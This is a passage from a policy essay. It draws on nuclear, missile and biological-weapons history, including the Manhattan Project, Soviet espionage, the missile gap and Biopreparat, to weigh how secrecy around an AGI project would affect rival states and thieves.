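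Secrecy was only part of why the United States did not attack, however. American officials also believed they could tolerate a small Chinese arsenal because their own was vastly larger. If they had expected the first Chinese bomb to give China permanent control over them, the same patchy intelligence might have made them more willing to attack, since the officials most alarmed by a Chinese bomb were the most willing to consider force. A government that regards AGI as decisive would see a rival's project more as Israel saw the Osirak reactor in 1981 than as Johnson saw the Chinese bomb, and data centres are at least as easy to find as a reactor.

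## What did secrecy about atomic bombs and missiles do to rivals?

China could hide parts of its bomb programme from American analysts, but not its existence. Twenty years earlier, the United States had tried to hide even the existence of its own programme, the Manhattan Project. Neither of two true stories about that project explains very well why the Soviet Union built a bomb when it did. People who worry about secrecy cite the Soviet physicist who guessed that the project existed because American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, while those who worry about theft cite the spy who gave Moscow the bomb's design.

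### The physicists who tried to stop publishing

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus gives off energy and a few more neutrons. If enough of these split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin discovered this splitting, called fission, in December 1938. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and had already persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret.

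According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilárd wrote in February 1939 to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists should perhaps stop publishing on it. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, answered the same suggestion with "Nuts!" But when experiments at Columbia showed that fission released neutrons, Fermi let his colleagues outvote him, and they asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers back.

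Szilárd's friends then proposed a wider scheme. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, the laboratories would share manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did a rival group in Washington.

Joliot's team refused because they didn't believe that everyone would keep to such a pact, and they expected to lose credit, and perhaps funding, to whoever broke it. They also thought private copies would reach Germany anyway. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. The publication prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments, and official research began in both countries,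 creating the first rival programmes.

American physicists stopped publishing on fission in the summer of 1940. Without any government involvement, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him any sensitive paper before publishing it. By then two physicists at Berkeley had already published the first step towards making plutonium, because they hadn't noticed its connection to bombs.

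The Americans withheld one result that probably mattered a lot. The kind of reactor they were planning needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi's group had found that carbon would work. German experimenters wrongly concluded that it wouldn't and relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

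This is good evidence that protecting a single insight can hold back a rival working on the same problem, although carbon was only one of the German project's difficulties. The secrecy also had a drawback, because allied British scientists thought carbon was an unlikely choice too.

### The German bomb that didn't exist

Szilárd also wanted the American government to build a bomb before Germany did. In August 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt of the danger. The fear was reasonable because Germans had discovered fission, one of the world's best physicists, Werner Heisenberg, was still in Germany, and German scientists had stopped publishing on fission when the war began.

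Germany never made a serious attempt to build an atomic bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway recounts that in 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg what resources he would need, and Heisenberg named a very small sum. Speer concluded that the physicists weren't eager. Holloway has seen an estimate that about a thousand people worked on the German project. The Manhattan Project employed more than a hundred thousand.

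Each side may have feared that the other would build a bomb. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that Heisenberg later said concern about an American bomb had changed the Nazi government's attitude to nuclear physics. He was not a neutral witness to his own career, but his claim fits the pattern Herz described, in which each side prepares because the other might.

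General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how close the Germans were to an atomic bomb. In November 1944 the team found papers in Strasbourg showing that they were far from building one. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's scientific leader, seems to have been convinced by the end of the year. But Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), which disputes the standard account of the German programme, reproduces a letter showing that the astronomer Gerard Kuiper and other members of Alsos were still worried in March 1945.

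By the time of the Strasbourg find, the United States had built its main plants, and the project continued, testing a bomb in July 1945, about ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Without the fear of a German bomb, the United States would probably have built one later, since it is hard to imagine Congress paying for such an uncertain project in peacetime. But less German secrecy would not have removed that fear, because nobody in Washington would have believed a German announcement in 1942 that Germany had given up on a bomb. The Allies needed a way to check, and they had none until they invaded.

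### What Flerov noticed

Georgy Flerov was a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. While serving in the armed forces, he looked through American journals, found no new papers on nuclear physics, and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start one too.

Flerov was right, and he had noticed the silence that Szilárd and Breit had worked for. His letter is the best-known example of secrecy revealing what it was meant to hide, and Russian accounts often credit him with restarting Soviet nuclear research. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British and American bombs, was more doubtful. In a 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that it isn't clear whether the letter by itself would have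 made a difference.

Moscow already had better evidence. In the summer of 1941, a committee of British scientists code-named MAUD reported that a bomb was feasible and would need only about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. A Soviet agent in London, almost certainly the civil servant John Cairncross, passed on the report, which reached Moscow in October, six months before Flerov wrote.

At first nobody in Moscow acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and a bomb would take years to build. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected a trap, because the information from his British agents seemed too good to be true. On 28 September 1942, after further reports that included news of German work, Stalin signed an order to investigate whether a uranium bomb was possible.

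Historians differ over who persuaded Stalin. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a critical review of Holloway's book, says that Beria first drew Stalin's attention to the American and British plans in early 1942. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, also attribute the Kremlin's new interest in its nuclear scientists to intelligence reports. In both accounts, spies alerted the Kremlin before Flerov did. If the American journals had kept printing harmless papers about fission, Flerov might have had nothing to write about, but Stalin would still have had the MAUD report.

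The project that followed was small. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, knew from the stolen reports how far behind he was. In September 1944 he wrote to Beria to complain that his support was weak compared with the "colossal" development of such work abroad (in the Wilson Center's translation). Holloway estimates that about a thousand people, or fewer, were working on the Soviet project in early 1945. In May, with the war in Europe over, Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

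Soviet leaders knew for more than three years that the United States and Britain were secretly building an atomic bomb, but they didn't try very hard to catch up.

### What espionage was worth

By 1945 Kurchatov was getting information from inside Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. His main source there was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team. Fuchs reported that plutonium nuclei split on their own too often for a simple design to work, so the bomb-makers would have to surround the plutonium with explosives and crush it inwards, a method called implosion. In June 1945 he sent a detailed description of the bomb.

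The first Soviet bomb, which Kurchatov's team tested on 29 August 1949, was more or less a copy of the American one. According to Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, the best estimates are that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American project. Theft therefore saved it roughly two or three years.

The spies couldn't solve every problem in the Soviet bomb project. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Soviet scientists searching Germany that year had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building his first experimental reactor. That find may have been worth a third to a half as much as all the stolen reports. Later the first plutonium reactor had to shut down for a year. The Soviet test shocked Americans by coming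 early, but it came two years after the 1947 date Kurchatov had originally promised.

The hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei, is a partial comparison. Fuchs had told Moscow about early American ideas for one, but these were misleading, and Holloway has found no evidence of later leaks. The United States tested a ten-megaton hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb based on a similar design in November 1955. The American lead was therefore about three years, shorter than the lead of just over four years on the atomic bomb, whose secrets had leaked.

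Theft may still have helped the Soviet Union. By the 1950s it had the reactors, factories and trained staff it had lacked in 1945, so any rival project would have gone faster. But this history suggests that a rival with good scientists and unlimited money will close a gap of a few years with or without spies. Protection can add a year or two to the gap, which matters a great deal if the leader needs that time but very little if the leader has no plan for it.

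According to Carnegie Corporation's summary, US officials discussed using the bomb to win concessions but never worked out a strategy for doing so. Holloway points out that the United States and the Soviet Union held no discussions about the substance of the problem between the bombing of Hiroshima and June 1946.

### Hiroshima and the Soviet crash programme

On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference near Berlin, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Witnesses disagree about Stalin's reply. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, heard only a thank-you, and Stalin's interpreter saw only a nod.

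Stalin certainly knew what Truman meant, because he had signed papers expanding his own project. Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam wrote in their memoirs that he talked afterwards about speeding up the project. Holloway has found no sign that Stalin sped it up before Hiroshima. Holloway has also found no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan to bomb Japan, and thinks the attack shocked him.

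On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria to build a bomb as fast as possible. The Soviet project changed from a research effort to a high-priority industrial one in the weeks after the bombing, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

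Holloway's account makes it possible to set what Soviet leaders learned beside what they did about it.

| When | What Soviet leaders learned | How they learned it | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1941 | Britain thought a bomb was feasible | A spy in London | Nothing at first |
| April 1942 | American physicists had stopped publishing | Flerov's letter | Started a small project in September, after more intelligence |
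| Early 1945 | How the plutonium bomb worked | Fuchs | Asked for a modest expansion |
| July 1945 | The United States had a new weapon | Truman | No known order |
| August 1945 | One bomb could destroy a city | The attack on Hiroshima | Began a crash programme within two weeks |
| Early 1950 | The United States would build a hydrogen bomb | Truman's public announcement | Ordered their own within a month |
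| November 1952 | The Americans had tested something, perhaps a hydrogen bomb | Incomplete intelligence | Paid it limited attention |
| Spring 1954 | American hydrogen bombs were extremely powerful | Radioactive debris from new tests | Found the design they tested in 1955 |

Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria ignored them because he was busy with the first atomic test. In early 1950, as soon as newspapers reported Truman's decision to pursue a hydrogen bomb, Beria asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them that February.

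The Soviet leadership generally responded weakly to secret projects it learned about from spies, even when the information was excellent, and strongly to public announcements and visible explosions. Part of the reason is that Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked, which no spy's report could do to Beria's satisfaction. It also showed that the United States was willing to use it.

The end of the war in Europe freed the money and people needed for a crash programme, but Hiroshima made Stalin want one. When Kurchatov and Beria made their request in May, after the German surrender, it was still modest.

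According to Holloway, Stalin feared American pressure more than an American attack. He expected the United States to use its atomic monopoly to dictate the terms of the peace. Neither tighter nor looser secrecy would have relieved that fear, because it came from the United States having a weapon that he lacked.

### Should the United States have told Stalin?

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought that keeping the atomic bomb project secret from the Soviet Union was a mistake. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and visited Los Alamos. In 1944 he met Churchill and Roosevelt to argue that they should tell the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb was finished, without explaining how to make one. He believed that other countries would learn to build the bomb anyway, and that an arms race was likely unless the powers agreed on controls. He thought an early approach might build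 enough trust to make agreement possible, and that this trust would be far harder to win once one side had the bomb and had kept it secret from the other.

Churchill disliked the idea and distrusted Bohr. In September 1944 he and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians. Fuchs had joined Los Alamos earlier that year.

Bohr tried again in June 1950 with an open letter to the United Nations that included parts of his wartime memoranda. By then the United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb. He argued for what he called an open world, with free access to information and free travel between countries. He reasoned that countries could not be sure about each other's weapons while they could hide their work, so openness had to come before lasting disarmament. The Korean War broke out sixteen days later, and the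 letter had little effect.

The standard reply to Bohr is that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever anyone told him. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he began his book agreeing with Bohr and finished it disagreeing. He finds it very hard to imagine Stalin treating the bomb as a common danger, and notes that Truman didn't either. Stalin might have taken a frank statement as a threat, since it would have meant telling him that the Americans had something he didn't.

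Holloway still thinks Truman should have told Stalin more at Potsdam. The Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, had recommended telling Stalin that the United States was working on it, knew the Soviets were too, and wanted to discuss what to do after the war. Holloway believes this might have made later relations between the two countries less hostile.

This more modest version of Bohr's case seems right. Once Fuchs had reported from Los Alamos, hiding the project's existence from Stalin protected nothing and only insulted him. American officials didn't know how much Stalin knew, but they had some intelligence that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb. They could have acknowledged their project while still guarding the design. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb at about the same time, and the 1946 negotiations over international control might still have failed,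 but they would have begun on slightly better terms.

### The missile gap

Soviet secrecy about missiles in the late 1950s affected the United States much more than American secrecy about the bomb affected Stalin, partly because the Soviet government also boasted about its missiles.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later claimed falsely that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The rocket was huge and slow to prepare, so he had decided to deploy very few and wait for a better one.

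American analysts could see the tests but not the factories, so they mostly estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build. Some 1958 forecasts put the total at several hundred by 1960 or 1961. The United States had few ICBMs at the time, and the predicted Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. If the gap was real, a Soviet surprise attack might destroy most American bombers on the ground.

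The US government has since declassified its National Intelligence Estimates, which set out the joint view of its intelligence agencies. They show how the agencies lowered their figures for mid-1961.

| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in mid-1961 |
| --- | --- |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| August 1960 | 50, 150 or 200, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100, with some agencies higher and some lower |
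| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

Even the last range was too high. The Soviet Union had four of these missiles at its one operational base, Plesetsk in the far north, while the United States had about forty.

When hard evidence is scarce, each organisation has room to believe what suits it. In August 1960, the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest.

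U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 and found no large deployment of missiles. But they had photographed only part of the country, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but he couldn't say why without revealing what the flights had found. His silence prolonged the fear of a gap, which had arisen because of Soviet secrecy. Senator John Kennedy campaigned on the gap that year and won the presidency.

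From August 1960 the United States had Corona, a satellite that dropped capsules of film back to earth. Its first successful mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The more territory the photographs covered, the more an analyst could conclude from finding no missile bases in them. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the Soviet Union has five bases or none. If photographs cover a tenth of the possible sites, they would miss all five bases 59% of the time, so finding none lowers the chance that the bases exist only from 50% to 37%. If the photographs cover 60% of the sites, finding none lowers it to about 1%.

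In October 1961 the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. This calmed Americans, but it also showed Khrushchev that his bluff had failed. A year later he put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, probably partly to make up for the ICBMs he didn't have. So exposing a rival's weakness can be dangerous too, if the rival had been relying on keeping it secret.

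The American build-up continued after the missile gap disappeared. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. In a speech that September, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He explained that in 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles but could have built many, and the United States had insured itself against that. Satellite photographs could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not how many it intended to build.

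The Soviet Union then caught up. Holloway says its leaders decided after the Cuban missile crisis to match the American numbers, less for military reasons than because they thought the United States would not otherwise treat them as equals.

Soviet concealment therefore did not delay the United States, which was already ahead. It let Khrushchev exaggerate his strength for about four years, and it helped to provoke an American build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind. The United States would have built ICBMs anyway, since it had made them a top priority in 1955, but on McNamara's account it would have built fewer. Khrushchev's boasts deserve much of the blame, because silence alone would have frightened Americans less, but he could keep making them only because nobody could check them.

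### How AI differs

Governments owned both projects, and neither project sold anything to the public. AI companies differ on both counts, which changes what a rival can learn and what a thief can use.

A rival can buy access to an AI company's products, or read what other customers say about them, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's claims. Khrushchev could exaggerate about his missiles for four years because nobody outside the Soviet Union could test one. An AI company that exaggerates to impress investors will usually have to release the model, and its competitors will test it within days. If a project moved its best models onto an isolated network, rivals could no longer test them, and counting its data centres from space would reveal less than counting missiles did.

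Going quiet would also attract more attention now than it did in 1942, when Flerov had trouble getting anyone to listen, because governments and companies follow the leading AI developers' releases closely. If a leading developer stopped publishing and selling its best models, many people would suspect a secret project, as Flerov did, although the silence could also mean that a model had failed or that the company wanted to keep its methods from competitors. A project that guarded its weights closely but kept selling some products would give rivals less reason for suspicion.

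Private ownership makes an agreement not to publish harder to keep. Joliot's team refused Szilárd's request to withhold results because they expected others to publish first and take the credit and the money. AI companies have the same worry on a larger scale, and their employees take what they know with them when they move between firms. Breit's voluntary censorship worked among a small number of physicists in the summer of 1940, when the fall of France to Germany gave them a much stronger motive for secrecy than companies have had so far.

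Theft is more damaging in AI than it was with the bomb. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a description of the American design in June 1945, but they still needed four years, several reactors and hundreds of thousands of workers to make a copy. Someone who steals a model's weights already has a working copy. Stealing algorithmic insights is closer to what Fuchs did, because the thief still has to train a model. The two or three years that espionage saved the Soviet Union are a better guide to this kind of theft than to the theft of weights.

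The strongest lesson of the nuclear record is that a demonstration provokes rivals more than a guarded secret does. That lesson is harder to apply to AI. Stalin learned in a single morning what the bomb could do, whereas AI companies have been showing the public what their models can do for years. Rivals may already have had most of the shock that hiding an AGI project would be meant to prevent. If they haven't, secrecy would at best postpone the shock until someone used the system in a way that was impossible to miss.

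## What happened when secret biological defence looked like attack?

Jervis's problem of telling attack from defence is hardest in biology, because defending a country against germ warfare requires many of the same organisms, fermenters and sealed spray chambers as preparing to wage it. A ballistic missile is plainly a weapon, but a flask of anthrax bacteria could be for making a weapon or for testing a vaccine against one. Tucker's 2004 article *Biological Threat Assessment* says that the distinction between defensive and offensive research is largely a matter of intent.

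The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, also mostly separates defence from attack by purpose. It lets a state keep microbes for protective or other peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that suit those purposes. Only the ban on bombs and other means of delivery applies whatever the owner intends. To learn what a laboratory's microbes are for, an outsider has to talk to the staff, read their papers or look around the building, and secrecy prevents all three. If secret protection by itself frightens rivals, we would expect to see that in biology.

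### The programme behind the treaty

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it would give up its offensive biological weapons. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years and converted its research centre at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and its factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas. It also invited senior Soviet officials to visit. Slides from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describe the officials' response as dismissive and disdainful.

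Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), written for the US House of Representatives, recounts that the British draft banned research and provided for inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions before their countries signed the treaty in April 1972.

A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme grew to 40 or 50 sites under three ministries and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight factories stood ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order. Soviet scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to look for microbes that could resist antibiotics or get past vaccines.

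Biopreparat hid its work behind two cover stories. Each institute had an "open legend" that it did civilian research and, behind that, a "closed legend" that it did defensive military research. Only people with a special clearance were supposed to know that the work was for attack. At one institute, Vector, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. Igor Domaradski, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought only someone very naive would fail to guess the real purpose.

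The Soviet Union passed off its biological weapons programme as defence, which makes it harder for anyone else with a secret laboratory to be believed when they say their work is defensive. But the cover story also worked. After anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, American officials complained several times, and Soviet officials denied everything. American intelligence about the programme was thin, and nobody has shown that the United States restarted its own. The largest biological weapons programme in history seems to have provoked no American equivalent, probably in part because the Soviet Union hid it so well.

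### Did Moscow think the renunciation was a trick?

One explanation for the Soviet expansion is that Moscow didn't believe the United States had stopped, and that American intelligence had encouraged this mistake. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed false information to Soviet spies to mislead Soviet weapons scientists. One of their channels was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans. After the announcement of November 1969, the FBI and the Army used their channels to claim that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive programme. The White House's National Security Council and the CIA found out only in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

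Ending the disinformation did not undo its effects. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a historian's blog post, raises the question of how anyone can withdraw disinformation. If Washington had admitted inventing part of Moscow's intelligence, Moscow would have had little reason to believe the admission either.

In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, describes the false reports that reached Moscow through Polyakov. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* reproduces a newsletter's account of remarks Garthoff made at a Princeton conference the following year. According to that account, American deception may have led the Soviets to believe that the United States was violating the convention, and so encouraged them to violate it too. The account is second-hand, and the operation Garthoff mentioned used a different double agent and mainly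 concerned chemical weapons.

In the fullest history of the programme, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake by the United States". *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, reports a claim that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. Two years after the book came out, Leitenberg told Congress he thought the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to cheat.

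The false messages arrived in the two years before the Central Committee's decision, which fits Garthoff's suspicion. Soviet officials also told scientists at military institutes that the Americans were doing the same thing. As late as 1990, Lev Zaikov, the party secretary in charge of the defence industry, repeated this in a memo to Mikhail Gorbachev. But the story would have been useful to officials whether or not they believed it, and the secret police who told it to Biopreparat's scientists never gave them any evidence.

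Leitenberg's case against an effect rests on a lack of evidence for one. None of the available Politburo papers mentions the American messages, none of the people he interviewed had heard of them, and Soviet intelligence never found a place in the United States where the supposed programme could have been. But the party papers he obtained date from 1986 to 1992, so they are poor evidence of what a few leaders believed in 1971. The interviews are somewhat better evidence, because he spoke to Politburo staff and foreign ministry officials as well as scientists.

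There are also simpler explanations. In 1971 four leading scientists sent the Central Committee a memorandum promising that genetics could produce weapons that older methods could not. The CISSM slides call their motive parochial, since they wanted money for molecular genetics. The American withdrawal also gave the Soviet Union a chance to get ahead. The programme had begun in 1928, when almost no other country had one, so fear of the Americans can't explain why it existed.

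On this evidence, American deception probably did not cause the Soviet expansion, though it may have made the expansion easier to justify. Lying to a rival, as the United States did, misleads it more than securing a project and saying nothing about it.

The Soviet programme demonstrably also got technique from the United States. After the Second World War, Soviet scientists learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the American programme. A later Soviet bomblet (a small bomb that a larger one scatters) closely resembled an American design that the Pentagon had declassified. Leitenberg adds that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme. American openness about methods did not reassure the Soviet Union, but it helped Soviet scientists build weapons, much as people who worry about algorithmic insights spreading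 would predict.

### Three projects nobody had declared

For about two decades after joining the convention, the United States conducted its defensive research fairly openly and described it to Congress in detailed annual reports. In the late 1990s, as officials grew more worried about terrorism, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies began doing some of it in secret. On 4 September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three of these secret projects, which Tucker describes.

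| Project | Who ran it | What it involved | What it was meant to find out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | A plan to reproduce a Russian strain of genetically modified anthrax | Whether the American vaccine worked against it |
| Clear Vision | A contractor for the CIA | Rebuilding and testing a Soviet bomblet | How well it spread its contents |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | A mock weapons factory made from equipment anyone could buy | Whether such a factory could mass-produce a stand-in for anthrax |

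A defender could reasonably ask these questions. The government said all three projects were legal because their purpose was defensive. Several international lawyers disagreed about Clear Vision, because the treaty bans the means of delivery outright. They believed the ban was unconditional so that no state could collect all the parts of a weapon and call it research.

The secrecy probably did more damage than the experiments. Members of the convention exchange yearly declarations about their biological work. The United States had long presented its declarations as a model, but it had left these projects out of them. Tucker thinks that if Iran had done the same work in secret, Washington would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the convention.

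A state that doesn't declare its defensive work also loses a way to show that it is honest, and makes real cheating by other states harder to recognise. Suppose we initially think a laboratory is equally likely to be working on attack or defence, and that 90% of offensive laboratories hide their work. If only 10% of defensive laboratories hide theirs, a laboratory that hides its work has a 90% chance of being offensive. If 60% of defensive laboratories do, the chance is only 60%.

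### The dispute over threat assessment

The attacks of 11 September came a week after the *Times* story, and soon afterwards someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists. By 2004 the government was asking for $7.6 billion a year for civilian biodefence, up from $414 million at the time of the attacks. Part of the money went to a new National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) at Fort Detrick, where the offensive programme had been based.

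One of NBACC's jobs was to work out what a future attacker might do. In February 2004 its deputy director, Lieutenant Colonel George Korch, told a pest control conference that NBACC would study 16 subjects, including the genetic engineering of pathogens and new ways of delivering them. Anyone could download the slides from his talk until the link stopped working.

The slides prompted a commentary, *Biodefense crossing the line*, by Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel (2004). They feared that some of this work would take the United States from defence into offence and so break the convention. They were hard to dismiss as outsiders, because James Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, and Richard Spertzel had worked at the army's own biodefence institute and for the UN commission that disarmed Iraq.

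Tucker objected partly on practical grounds. He thought the terrorists of the time had only crude methods, so it was premature to invent advanced pathogens to prepare for them. Scientists who try to guess an enemy's next weapon also tend to assume the enemy thinks as they do. Anything they create could leak, most likely through a trusted insider, because a culture fits in a small plastic vial. Tucker also describes a "biological security dilemma", in which rivals who feared an American breakthrough might start similar programmes, and these could drift from defence into offence.

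Tucker also makes a criticism that applies directly to guarding an AI project. After 2001, the United States tightened physical security and restricted access at laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The aim was to prevent theft, not to hide anything from foreign governments, but Tucker says the rules made the research less transparent just when outsiders most needed reassurance.

Supporters of the work reply that a defender can't prepare for a threat without understanding it. Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, call such research critical to national biodefence, because good threat assessments should show policymakers which countermeasures to develop and buy first. Project Jefferson is a fair example, since Russia would not share its modified anthrax and researchers can't test a vaccine against a strain they don't have. Colonel Gerald Parker,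 a Homeland Security official, also promised that NBACC would not make microbes more dangerous just to see what happened, and might do so only if confirmed information showed that someone else already had.

Parker's promise addresses the worry about needless inventions, but foreign governments could not check it. *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* attributes the controversy partly to this lack of public information and partly to widely different estimates of the harm the research could do. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* concludes that such projects make biological attacks more likely by weakening the international norm against deliberately causing disease.

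These are arguments about what might happen. Tucker names no country that started or expanded a weapons programme because of Jefferson, Clear Vision, Bacchus or NBACC. Foreign complaints would not be enough evidence either, because a government can complain without being alarmed. For about four decades, the Soviet Union accused the United States of using biological weapons, most famously in the Korean War, and Leitenberg says that all of those accusations were fabricated.

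Tucker wanted the United States to declare all its biological defence projects, including the classified ones, but leave out technical details that could help an attacker. He also wanted officials from several agencies to check whether secret work complied with the treaty, because each agency was then judging its own. These changes would have removed much of the secrecy that worries rivals while keeping most of the protection against theft.

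### Inspectors in both directions

The Soviet programme began to collapse in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied the programme existed, although Politburo papers show he knew about it. His military officials also lied to him, so he did not know everything.

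He did agree to let American and British experts visit some Biopreparat sites. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, described them in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to check compliance with treaties. The negotiations took so long that the hosts had time to clean up. The visitors reached four institutes in January 1991. Officials at one kept them out of the plague laboratories by claiming a quarantine. At another, technicians admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said suspicious milling machines were for grinding salt.

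The Soviet Union demanded visits in return. In December 1991 its inspectors saw derelict pre-1969 bunkers and weapons-filling lines at American sites. They claimed that the United States had merely put its programme into storage.

In September 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and signed a joint statement with the United States and Britain known as the Trilateral Agreement. Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the agreement promised unlimited access to non-military sites, including samples and staff interviews. The three governments left military sites to a working group.

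In October 1993 and January 1994, the Western teams visited four Russian sites, one of them for the second time. They found signs at three sites that biological work had gone on after 1975, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. These signs supported what Pasechnik had said. But every site could also have served peaceful purposes, and Kelly concedes that the visits produced no "smoking gun". The inspectors relied heavily on defectors and satellite pictures to judge what their hosts told them.

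The Russians in turn visited two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was worried about its commercial secrets and let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm the company, but they turned much of the American drug industry against inspections.

Talks then stalled over the rules for future visits. Russia wanted to limit each visit to two days and to define sites narrowly. According to the CISSM slides, it also insisted on settling every definition before anyone could enter a military site, and demanded access to American military laboratories abroad. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their old programmes, but Russia's account of its own fell far short of what they expected. The process ended in 1996, when a letter from the Russian foreign minister went unanswered. In 2014 Russia's three main military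 laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

Russia deserves most of the blame, because it alone had a programme to account for and its demand for equal treatment let it answer every question with one of its own. But Western governments also lost interest, because they had other business with President Yeltsin and did not want to weaken him.

In 2001, after six years of negotiation, the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention. Kelly believes the drug industry's hostility contributed to the decision, and Tucker says the government also feared that inspectors might expose its classified threat-assessment research. American secrecy about supposedly defensive work therefore helped block a system that might have made cheating like the Soviet Union's harder.

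### From pathogens to AI models

American secrecy may have fed suspicion abroad, while Soviet secrecy hid the kind of offensive weapons programme that others feared. When the United States renounced its biological weapons and offered to show its laboratories, the Soviet Union did not become more open. An AI project that published its plans might calm a rival arming out of fear, but it would have little effect on one arming for advantage, and it could not count on learning anything in return.

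AI developers carry out threat assessments too. A developer has to get a model to attempt a cyberattack to find out whether it could carry one out, and may have to remove the model's safeguards to find out how much harm a thief could do with it. A rival who learns of such tests can't easily tell whether they are meant for defence or for building a weapon. If every leading project runs these tests in secret, a project that is building a weapon won't stand out from the rest.

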